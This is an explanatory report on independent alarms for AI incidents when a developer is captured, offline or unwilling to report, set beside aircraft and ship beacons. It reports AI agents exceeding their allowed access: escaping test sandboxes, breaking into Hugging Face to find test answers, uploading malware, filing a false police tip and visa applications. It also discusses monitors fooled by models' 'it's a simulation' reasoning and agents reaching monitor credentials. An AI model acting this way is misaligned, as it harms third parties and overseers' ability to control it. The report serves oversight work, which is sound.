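# Independent, automatic incident alerts for AI systems whose developer has failed

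## What an independent incident signal is, and when a developer cannot send one

An incident signal is a short message telling someone outside an AI company that something has gone wrong with one of the company's AI systems. A fuller incident report comes later and explains what happened and why. Normally the company that built the system, its developer, notices the trouble and decides whom to tell. In a loss of control, people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found that detecting such incidents relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by independent evaluators.

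An independent incident signal is for cases where that arrangement fails and the alert has to come from a source other than the developer. Aircraft carry a device for this purpose. Researchers have proposed several parts of such a system for AI, but no deployed system appears to combine them.

Definitions of "incident" also vary, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and the EU's AI Act both tie the term to harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also counts near misses. The wider definition suits an alarm better because the developer may never see the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stolen model weights, the numbers that make a model work. The developer can observe the theft,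 but the damage happens on other people's systems.

### Beacon, recorder and switch

People easily confuse an incident signal with a recorder or a shutdown switch. A plane crash shows the difference. On August 9, 2010, a float plane with nine people aboard hit a wooded mountainside near Aleknagik, Alaska. It carried an emergency locator transmitter, a beacon that crash forces switch on automatically. The beacon's only function is to broadcast the aircraft's identity and position to satellites, which relay them to rescuers.

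The pilot died in the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aleknagik, Alaska* (2011) attributes the accident to the pilot's temporary unresponsiveness. Investigators could not establish why the pilot was unresponsive, and the report cites the lack of a cockpit recorder as part of the difficulty. A working beacon would not have helped them find the reason.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a recorder in this sense for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The recorder is a log kept outside the environment that the agents can influence, and it is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected but not necessarily prevented. Tampering is a practical worry, since investigators of a 2026 incident at OpenAI documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts. The EU AI Act already requires high-risk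 systems to record events automatically, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes. That paper's own design needs copies on another machine to reveal that an intruder has cut off the end of a log. Even a perfect log only records events, so somebody has to read it before it can alert anyone to an incident.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that someone also needs the authority to press the button and evidence that justifies doing so. Even the stop button on an escalator can go unused. In February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station walked past a man caught in the steps of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.

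A stop can also work before anyone knows where an incident came from. Perez recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A beacon on OpenAI's side could have supplied the missing information without stopping anything.

### The chain from sensing to acting

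A beacon is useful only if six things work. The table compares the aircraft device with an imagined equivalent for an AI developer. The trigger is the condition that sets off an alert without a person deciding to send it, and the receiver is the outside party that must respond.

| Link | Aircraft beacon | Imagined AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A switch detects crash forces | An instrument measures data leaving the building where the model runs |
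| Triggering | The switch activates the transmitter | The flow passes a level fixed in advance |
| Sending | The radio transmits through an external antenna | The instrument transmits over its own line |
| Authenticating | The message identifies the aircraft and gives contact details for its owner | A cryptographic signature ties the message to that instrument |
| Receiving | Satellites relay the message to rescue organisations | A staffed desk outside the company takes the message |
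| Acting | Rescuers go to the coordinates | The receiver calls the people who can contain the incident |

The United Nations disaster-risk office, UNDRR, defines an *early warning system* as having four elements (knowledge of the risk, detection, communication and readiness to respond) and warns that a failure in one could make the whole system fail. Gomez and colleagues found a similar dependence when they applied a set of escalation rules to ten AI incidents. For example, a threshold is useless if it needs data that nobody holds.

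In the Alaska crash, the beacon came out of its mounting tray, where a Velcro strap had held it, and its antenna cable pulled out, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011). A rescuer later found the beacon loose on the cabin floor, switched on. No satellite or search aircraft had picked up its signals, although its crash switch and both radio signals worked normally in a bench test.

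The plane crashed at about 2:42 p.m. Nobody asked after it until about 6:15, when the manager of the lodge it had left called its destination to ask when it would be back. Until then, nobody outside could tell the broken beacon from an uneventful flight, because no alert arrives in either case. Volunteers spotted the wreck at about 7:30, nearly five hours after the crash, but bad weather and darkness kept military rescuers away until morning. Five people died at the scene and four were seriously injured. The NTSB thought rescuers could probably have set out hours earlier if the beacon's antenna had been attached.

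### How a developer fails

The hardest case for an incident signal is a developer that has lost control of its own systems. An intruder, or conceivably the AI system itself, could take over the machines that report on the model's condition and keep sending reassuring messages, which would be worse for outsiders than hearing nothing. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains why signing the messages does not solve this. A signature shows only that the sender held a certain key. If an intruder has swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the software can go on signing well-formed records that are no longer true. Sokolov writes that in any self-report "the witness is also the suspect". A signal for this case therefore has to draw on evidence that the intruder cannot rewrite, and the receiver must be prepared to believe the signal over the developer's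 own all-clear.

A reported break-in at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bears on whether such a takeover is realistic. In October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup only months old, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems while working under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, and AI agents then got in in less than 12 hours. The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other firms, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

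Anthropic says that Cathedral reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, and did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It also told federal officials. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the original Washington Post story, Anthropic saw no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

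Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice. Its report presented the break-in as evidence that flaws in ordinary office software can compromise even very advanced organisations. Both sides have a commercial interest. Cathedral sells AI cybersecurity to the US government, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) observes that a frightening report is its best advertisement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

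Even by Anthropic's account, outsiders were reading a leading developer's internal messages, and a company in trouble would probably use those same office systems to organise a warning. But in neither account did Cathedral silence a monitor or forge an all-clear, and Anthropic's monitoring did catch part of the activity. The episode is good evidence that getting in is cheap, but only indirect evidence that an intruder could take over a developer's alarms. A July intrusion at OpenAI got closer to the core technical systems. Infobae reports that three researchers from a firm called Hacktron AI started with a booby-trapped image on a public forum and reached the internal code repository within 72 hours, after spending under $3,000 on AI.

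The problem is simpler when a developer's systems are offline or destroyed, because nobody is forging anything. Sending the signal requires power and a communication link that survive whatever disabled those systems. Otherwise, someone outside has to treat the developer's silence as the alarm, which works only if the developer normally sends a heartbeat, a message at regular intervals confirming that all is well.

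A developer can also become insolvent and lose all its staff while a customer still runs its model on rented computers. An alert sent only to the developer's own duty desk then goes unseen, and one that depends on a subscription stops when the bills go unpaid. An aircraft beacon's message includes coordinates as well as the owner's contact details, so rescuers can act even if nobody answers the phone. An AI signal would likewise have to identify someone else who can intervene, such as the cloud company hosting the model or the deployer (an organisation that uses a system built by another).

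Often the developer has not noticed the incident. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The incidents date back as far as April, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. Anthropic found them in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026). Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents in more routine settings. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A separate transmitter does not help if it only passes on the developer's own readings. This case calls for separate sensing, ideally by parties who see things the developer does not, such as cloud providers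 and victims.

Finally, the developer may know about an incident and prefer not to report it. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the AI laboratories and cloud operators that generate the most telling signs of a loss of control have no obligation to disclose them and do not always have a reason to want to. Proposals that rely on the developer to raise the alarm do not solve this problem. For example, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) urges developers to write protocols for reporting worrying behaviour and to build internal circuit-breakers as the earliest line of defence. This is sensible advice for a developer that is competent and willing to report incidents.

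Automatic alerts prevent a developer from hiding an incident to protect its reputation only if the developer cannot suppress the signal. A company that controls the device can raise the alert threshold, block the connection or feed the sensor harmless data. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, so equipment that ran automatically still produced the results the company wanted.

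### Four meanings of "independent"

Each of these failures interrupts the alert process at a different step, so a signal that is independent of the developer in one respect can still depend on it entirely in another. Four respects matter most.

Separate hardware means that the alarm does not run on the machine it monitors, though the degree of separation varies. Sokolov's proposal relies on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what software is running on it, and that hardware can be a security chip inside the same computer. In a takeover, such a chip can show that an intruder has altered the software, even if the software reports otherwise, but a fire in the server room would destroy the chip along with the computer.

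The network matters because a separate device that relies on the company's ordinary internet connection cannot get its alert out when that connection fails, much as the Alaskan beacon could not get its signal out without its antenna. The route also has to avoid shared suppliers. Cathedral got in through software that thousands of unrelated companies use, and an outside receiver might well use it too.

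Credentials are the passwords and cryptographic keys that let someone send, change or silence an alert. If the developer's administrators hold them, anyone who takes over an administrator's account can use them too, even if the alert system has its own hardware and cables. This dependence is probably the easiest to overlook, because a wiring diagram doesn't show it.

Ownership determines who pays for the alarm and who can order it switched off. Sokolov compares the alarm to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. People trust the recording because the crew controls neither step. Separate ownership matters most when the developer is insolvent or unwilling. The other three forms of separation do little in that case, because an owner can usually reconfigure what it owns. Some trust is still necessary. With attestation, as Sokolov concedes, one has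 to trust the chip's maker and whoever checks the chip's statements instead.

The four also have to hold at the same time, because one event can disable several supposedly separate safeguards together, which is known as common-cause failure. Outside ownership also has a drawback. *Signals in the Noise* points out that the bodies with a mandate to oversee AI often lack the technical means and the information to detect a loss of control, so an outside owner may be unable to tell when an alarm should go off, even if it is best placed to keep that alarm trustworthy.

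## How AI incidents are noticed and reported today

Several AI incidents in 2026 provide some evidence of how well outsiders can detect such incidents, who notices them in ordinary conditions, and how slowly the news can spread. In most of them, an AI model under test reached real systems on the internet that its developer had not meant it to touch. Every developer involved stayed in business and in control of its own communications, so these cases cannot show how an alert would get out of a wrecked or captured company.

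### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and could fetch software only through an internal package server. They found flaws in that server, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

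Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model searches the company's security data for signs of trouble, and several of those signs together revealed the break-in. The last recorded action by the intruding agents came after staff had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). On July 16 the company announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement, but it still did not know whose agents they were. Much of the activity fell on a weekend. One of the company's fixes was to have serious alerts page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people had reacted more slowly than the software.

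OpenAI saw signs of a problem weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27, a security monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the package server, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

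On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder in its systems had used them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI discovered its own role. When it disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity.

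OpenAI's sensors worked several times, but the company was worse at deciding what to do next. If the June 27 alert had gone automatically to an outside receiver, it would have arrived two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The receiver might still have dismissed it, because the alert concerned a port sweep, a check of many network connections to see which are open, which is easy to explain away during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's own staff did so, though they knew far more about the test than an outsider would. The administrator takeover that investigators found on July 5 would have been a much better trigger.

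During the incident, agents also came fairly close to compromising OpenAI's alarms. On July 19 they spread through part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, the agents were reading the secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI's timeline records no attempt to silence the tool. An alert sent outside the company automatically at 12:03 would have been beyond the agents' reach. If it had waited for a person's decision, the agents would have had up to five and a half hours to interfere.

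### Incidents found in old transcripts

In Anthropic's case, the developer noticed the incidents first, but months late. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs on July 23 and by the next day had identified the three break-ins it disclosed on July 30, the oldest of them from April. It began notifying the affected organisations on July 27 and at first reached two of the three, neither of which had noticed anything. According to a later assessment by Anthropic (2026), a fourth break-in, from January, was found only in August because the first search had missed a batch of transcripts.

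Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the test machines connected. Traffic leaving a supposedly offline machine is probably one of the simplest things for an alarm to detect. Rep. Casar's office has asked Anthropic twice whether anyone at the company or at its testing partner, Irregular, saw such traffic before July 23. In the second letter, the office complained that Anthropic's reply to the first did not address the question.

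In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. This outside safeguard limited the damage but did not reveal that an AI company's test had caused it.

The same case exposes a weakness in monitors that read a model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors over the incident transcripts, it found that those that review reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

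Anthropic then looked for less serious cases. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it extended the search to tests in which models had internet access by design. Two of the cases Anthropic found involved government websites.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. A spam filter caught the tip, so no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan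 Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* (2026).

A Claude model also filed 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. The department did not process them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic discovered the filings in late September and told the department on October 8, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, whereas MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. MeriTalk's dates are probably right, but if PJ Media's are, most of the applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

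### How long the delays were

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists delays of 72 days for the Philadelphia tip, 84 days for an Australian case and roughly four months for a case at Google. These figures measure different things. The 72 days run from the tip to Anthropic's discovery of it, which matches the dates in the police statement. The police waited another nine days, for a total of 81.

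The 84 days run from the breach of an Australian government system, apparently Services Australia's Medicare portal, to OpenAI's notice to the Australian authorities. The commentary dates neither event and cites no official statement, so this figure is weaker evidence than the Philadelphia figure. The four months run from May, when Google's Gemini broke into three companies, to Google's confirmation of the break-ins. That timing fits The Indian Express's September report of the break-ins, but it does not show when the three companies themselves found out.

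| Case (2026) | Who noticed first | Delay before the developer told the affected party | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 9–13 | Hugging Face, through its own monitoring | 7 days after the last action | Hugging Face told law enforcement by July 16; OpenAI also notified the EU |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, from January | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | 3 to 4 months for the oldest case found in July; at least 6 months for the January case | Anthropic published the first three on July 30 |
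| False murder tip, July 18 | A spam filter blocked it; Anthropic identified it on September 28 | 81 days | The police were the affected party |
| Visa applications, May to August | Anthropic, in late September | 1 to 5 months | The State Department was the affected party; the White House heard on October 9 |
| OpenAI models at Services Australia | Unclear | 84 days, by TechRadar's count | The agency was the affected party |
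| Google's Gemini at three companies, May | Unclear | Unclear; Google confirmed the breach after about 4 months | Unclear |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have raised the alarm itself. It is unusually well equipped and faced thousands of hostile actions in a few days, but it still could not identify the source. In the other incidents, outsiders either noticed nothing or saw a symptom, such as spam or a malicious package, with no sign that an AI developer was behind it.

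An outside tester is better placed to report an incident because it knows which model it is running. According to Rep. Casar's office, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, revealed on August 4 that Mythos 5 agents had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not an escape. Because the institute disclosed the incident, the public did not have to wait for Anthropic to find it.

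These cases are a skewed sample, because the public learns of an incident if a victim or tester caught it, or if a developer looked for it and chose to publish it. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and estimates the true number at over 80. A captured developer would probably not search its transcripts at all, so the delays in the table are better read as a lower limit for the cases where an independent signal would matter.

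### What the law requires

Almost every legal duty to report an AI incident starts from somebody's awareness of it, and usually the developer's.

| Duty | Whose knowledge starts the clock | Time allowed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider's or, where applicable, the deployer's | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Tied to high-risk rules that the European Commission has proposed delaying |
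| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer's | Immediately | As above |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| White House demand of October 9 | The developer's, in practice | Immediately | No announced penalties; officials are designing the process |

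In the EU Act, a "provider" is roughly what this field calls a developer. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a national market surveillance authority once it has established a likely causal link, and in any case within the time limits in the table. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duties of Article 73.

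That fallback is the closest any of these laws comes to a plan for developer failure. It would work when a developer has gone bankrupt or offline while customers still run its system, but only if a deployer notices serious harm. It would not cover incidents inside the developer's own laboratory, where there is no deployer. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules to December 2027.

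Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, but this again depends on the developer knowing about the incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

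In the United States, California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services. The office must also give the public a way to report them, so the state does not rely entirely on developers for reports. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

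Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face break-in met all these conditions, especially the one about catastrophic risk. GovAI reports that California officials have since said it did not meet the threshold. The best-known AI safety law in the country therefore did not require anybody to report that an AI system had escaped its developer's containment and broken into another company. Arnold and Llerena also object to the order of events that the definition assumes. A developer often cannot tell whether its model was being deceptive until somebody investigates, but the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

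New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition and also put the duty on the developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, raise a further problem with New York's law, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot see what it does. A reporting deadline that starts only when the developer learns of an incident may therefore never begin. Matias and Zhang propose that everyone along the supply chain report incidents instead.

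The federal government began to act after the visa applications. On October 9 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair the harm. It said the process was "not optional", but named no penalty. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents to federal officials. MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering making reporting mandatory. The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027, 120 days after its creation on October 4.

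Reuters reported on December 3 that six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor with access to a company's logs could in principle notice what its staff had missed. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which would create a federal duty to report incidents, is still a proposal.

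### Voluntary practices and exchanges

On October 16, 2026, the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary key practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. Their central term, according to a summary by a law firm's staff in National Law Review (2026), is a "control incident", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that an attacker induces, for example by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, do not count as control incidents.

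The definition is much wider than California's. Hoefer notes that an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. By that standard, OpenAI's agents probably caused a control incident in May, when they first got onto the internet, about six weeks before they entered Hugging Face.

Several of the practices would also suit an independent alarm. These include monitors and logs that agents cannot access or interfere with, regular attempts to fool the monitors, "canaries" that reveal when an agent has strayed outside its boundary, and channels for outsiders to report problems. An organisation that has had an incident should tell everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those whose systems the agents used only to reach others. After meeting its legal duties, it should share details with NIST and the NSA. All of this depends on the operator, the organisation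 running the agents, knowing about the incident and being willing to report it.

The Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the document neglects the victims, few of whom were training or testing agents themselves. It lists places to monitor that the AI company can see, but leaves out the records of logins and access tokens in the systems where an agent ends up. Those records are useful because the agent does not write them, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. A warning after 84 days therefore leaves less than a week to save the evidence, and one after four months comes too late. Mitiga sells security services and would benefit if victims monitored more, but that does not change how little time these warnings leave.

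The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposes a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report unauthorised access to other people's systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, presumably counted from when the member learns of the incident. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. A company could not excuse an incident on the grounds that its model believed it was in a simulation, a belief Anthropic's models had written in their reasoning.

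SAFE's most promising feature for independent reporting is its broad membership. The draft invites cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI developers, so a cloud company that noticed something odd could file a report even if the developer said nothing. Government agencies would take part only as observers, so a report would reach people who can analyse it but not necessarily anyone with the power to intervene.

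GovAI's brief recommends seven changes to the official regimes. Two would require developers to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use as well. Others would require independent investigation of serious cases, specify which data developers must preserve, and ensure that they make repairs and share the lessons. GovAI also suggests trialling safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the consequences of reporting candidly. More reliable attribution of agents is the recommendation most relevant to outside alarms. If Hugging Face could have read the operator's identity from the intruding agents, it could have called OpenAI on July 13 instead of waiting to hear from it on July 20.

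### Whether developers should lead

It makes sense for these regimes to start with the developer, which has the transcripts, knows which tests were running, and is often the only party able to recognise an incident. The State Department received 20 incomplete forms through a public website and had little reason to suspect a language model. Outside investigators can also face practical obstacles. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines.

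Developers can also weed out false alarms. After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This crude search flagged 9.2 million. A closer review by Claude found no break-ins as serious as the four already known, which had involved seven test runs. An outside receiver that got every flag would have had more than a million to read for each run that mattered. A sensor on machines that should be offline would go off far less often, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to outside alarms, but it still shows how much context the developer contributes.

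An incident report depends on what the developer knows, and the deadline for filing it runs from when the developer learns of the incident. If a law allows 15 days from discovery, and discovery takes months, the developer can meet its deadline while the victim's evidence expires. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would be prompt under many reporting rules, but nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic found it.

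In early July, OpenAI's leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board, although their own staff had seen it. OpenAI has since promised severity-based escalation triggers and clearer rules about who can halt a test. These changes should help with the mistakes of June and July, but the triggers would alert people within OpenAI itself.

Even an honest first account can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of that description and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

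Developers also have reasons to say less than they know. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers found out is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to a safety researcher. SAFE offers its members no formal protection against such use. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in a case that OpenAI calls meritless.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a fast report would interfere with containing an incident, the law could at first require only a simple notice that something has happened, then a full account once the emergency is over. They have in mind a notice written by the developer, but a machine could send it, because such a short message requires no explanation of causes or judgement about deception.

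## Distress beacons in aircraft and ships

The distress beacon is the most developed alarm of this kind, and an accident can switch it on without help from the crew. Cospas-Sarsat (2026), the intergovernmental programme whose satellites pick up the signals, estimates that about 3.35 million beacons were in use at the end of 2024, including the hand-operated ones that hikers and sailors carry.

### How a ship's beacon works

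A ship's beacon has to break free before the ship sinks too deep. It sits in a bracket on the outside of the ship, usually held by a hydrostatic release. As the bracket sinks, water pressure on a diaphragm frees a spring-loaded blade, which cuts the bolt holding the beacon. The beacon then floats to the surface and starts transmitting.

IMO's *Performance Standards for Float-Free Emergency Position-Indicating Radio Beacons* (2019), from the UN's shipping agency, set out the requirements for beacons installed since July 2022. The beacon must free itself before it reaches a depth of four metres, whatever the ship's angle, and switch itself on once afloat. It must stay watertight for five minutes at ten metres and run for at least 48 hours on its battery. Survivors can tie it to a life raft with its cord, which must not be attached to the ship or get trapped in it. To prevent accidental alerts,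 the beacon must require two separate actions to switch it on by hand, and it must not start automatically after someone has lifted it out of the release mechanism.

### How an aircraft's beacon works

An aircraft's emergency locator transmitter normally stays with the wreck. *Emergency Locator Transmitters in the Era of More Electric Aircraft* (Martínez-Heredia, Portos and colleagues, 2026) lists its main parts as a battery, a crash sensor, a control unit, a transmitter and an antenna. The battery is separate from the aircraft's electrical system and must last 24 to 48 hours, depending on the type. Installers often put the beacon near the tail, which is more likely to survive.

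The sensor is usually a switch that closes under sudden deceleration. In most beacons it responds along only one axis, according to *A review of the effectiveness of emergency locator transmitters in aviation accidents* (2013) by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. Installers therefore mount the beacon level in an aeroplane, to catch a forward impact, and at 45 degrees in a helicopter. A pilot can often also switch the beacon on from the cockpit. A standard beacon sends its first message about 50 seconds after activation and repeats it about every 50 seconds, according to *GADSS and ELT(DT)s* (Sindou, 2026), a presentation from the Cospas-Sarsat secretariat.

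### From the beacon to a rescue centre

The message is a short digital burst on 406 MHz that identifies the beacon and the country that registered it. More than 80% of beacons now have a satellite-navigation receiver and can include their position. Many also broadcast a siren-like tone on 121.5 MHz, which nearby rescuers can follow to the source. Cospas-Sarsat stopped processing that older signal by satellite in 2009 because detection was unreliable and false alarms were common.

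A satellite passes the beacon's burst to a ground station, which generates an alert and sends it to a mission control centre. That centre forwards it to the rescue coordination centre responsible for the area. The satellites fly in three kinds of orbit, and how they find a beacon depends on the orbit.

| Orbit | Satellites in use, 2026 | How the system finds the position | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
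| Low, 700–1,000 km | 3 | From the change in the signal's frequency as the satellite passes over | A satellite has to come overhead, and the result can be two possible positions |
| Medium, 19,000–24,000 km | About 50 | By comparing the signal as several satellites receive it | Cospas-Sarsat expects to declare it fully operational only in 2026 |
| Geostationary, 35,786 km | 11 | It can only relay a position that the beacon sends | Without one, rescuers learn who is in trouble but not where |

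According to the ATSB in 2013, Australian rescuers could usually locate a beacon that sent its position within minutes, to about 120 metres. Other beacons took 90 minutes on average and sometimes five hours to locate, and then only to within about 5 km. Medium-orbit satellites, which entered initial service in 2023, should have shortened that wait considerably.

In November 2009 a small jet ditched at night near Norfolk Island in the Pacific. Eight minutes later, Australian rescuers received one transmission from its beacon, which gave the beacon's identity but not its position. The rescue boats went to the wrong place at first, but an airport firefighter spotted the survivors. All six people on board lived, though the beacon did little to help rescuers find them.

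Rescue centres receive the alert as a message in a standard format. It gives the type of beacon, the time of detection, the beacon's position if known, and whether a person or a sensor switched it on. Some newer beacons also receive an acknowledgement, so people in distress know their signal got through.

In 2024, Cospas-Sarsat alerts helped in 1,171 incidents in which rescuers saved 3,211 people, although 96.6% of alerts were false. In the last step of the chain, control centres pass alerts to the national contact points they serve. They regularly test whether these contact points will answer, and count only a deliberate reply, not an automatic receipt. In 2024, 21.8% of 165 contact points answered no more than half of the tests, and some never answered. Cospas-Sarsat reports that contact points generally did better after signing an agreement with their control centre.

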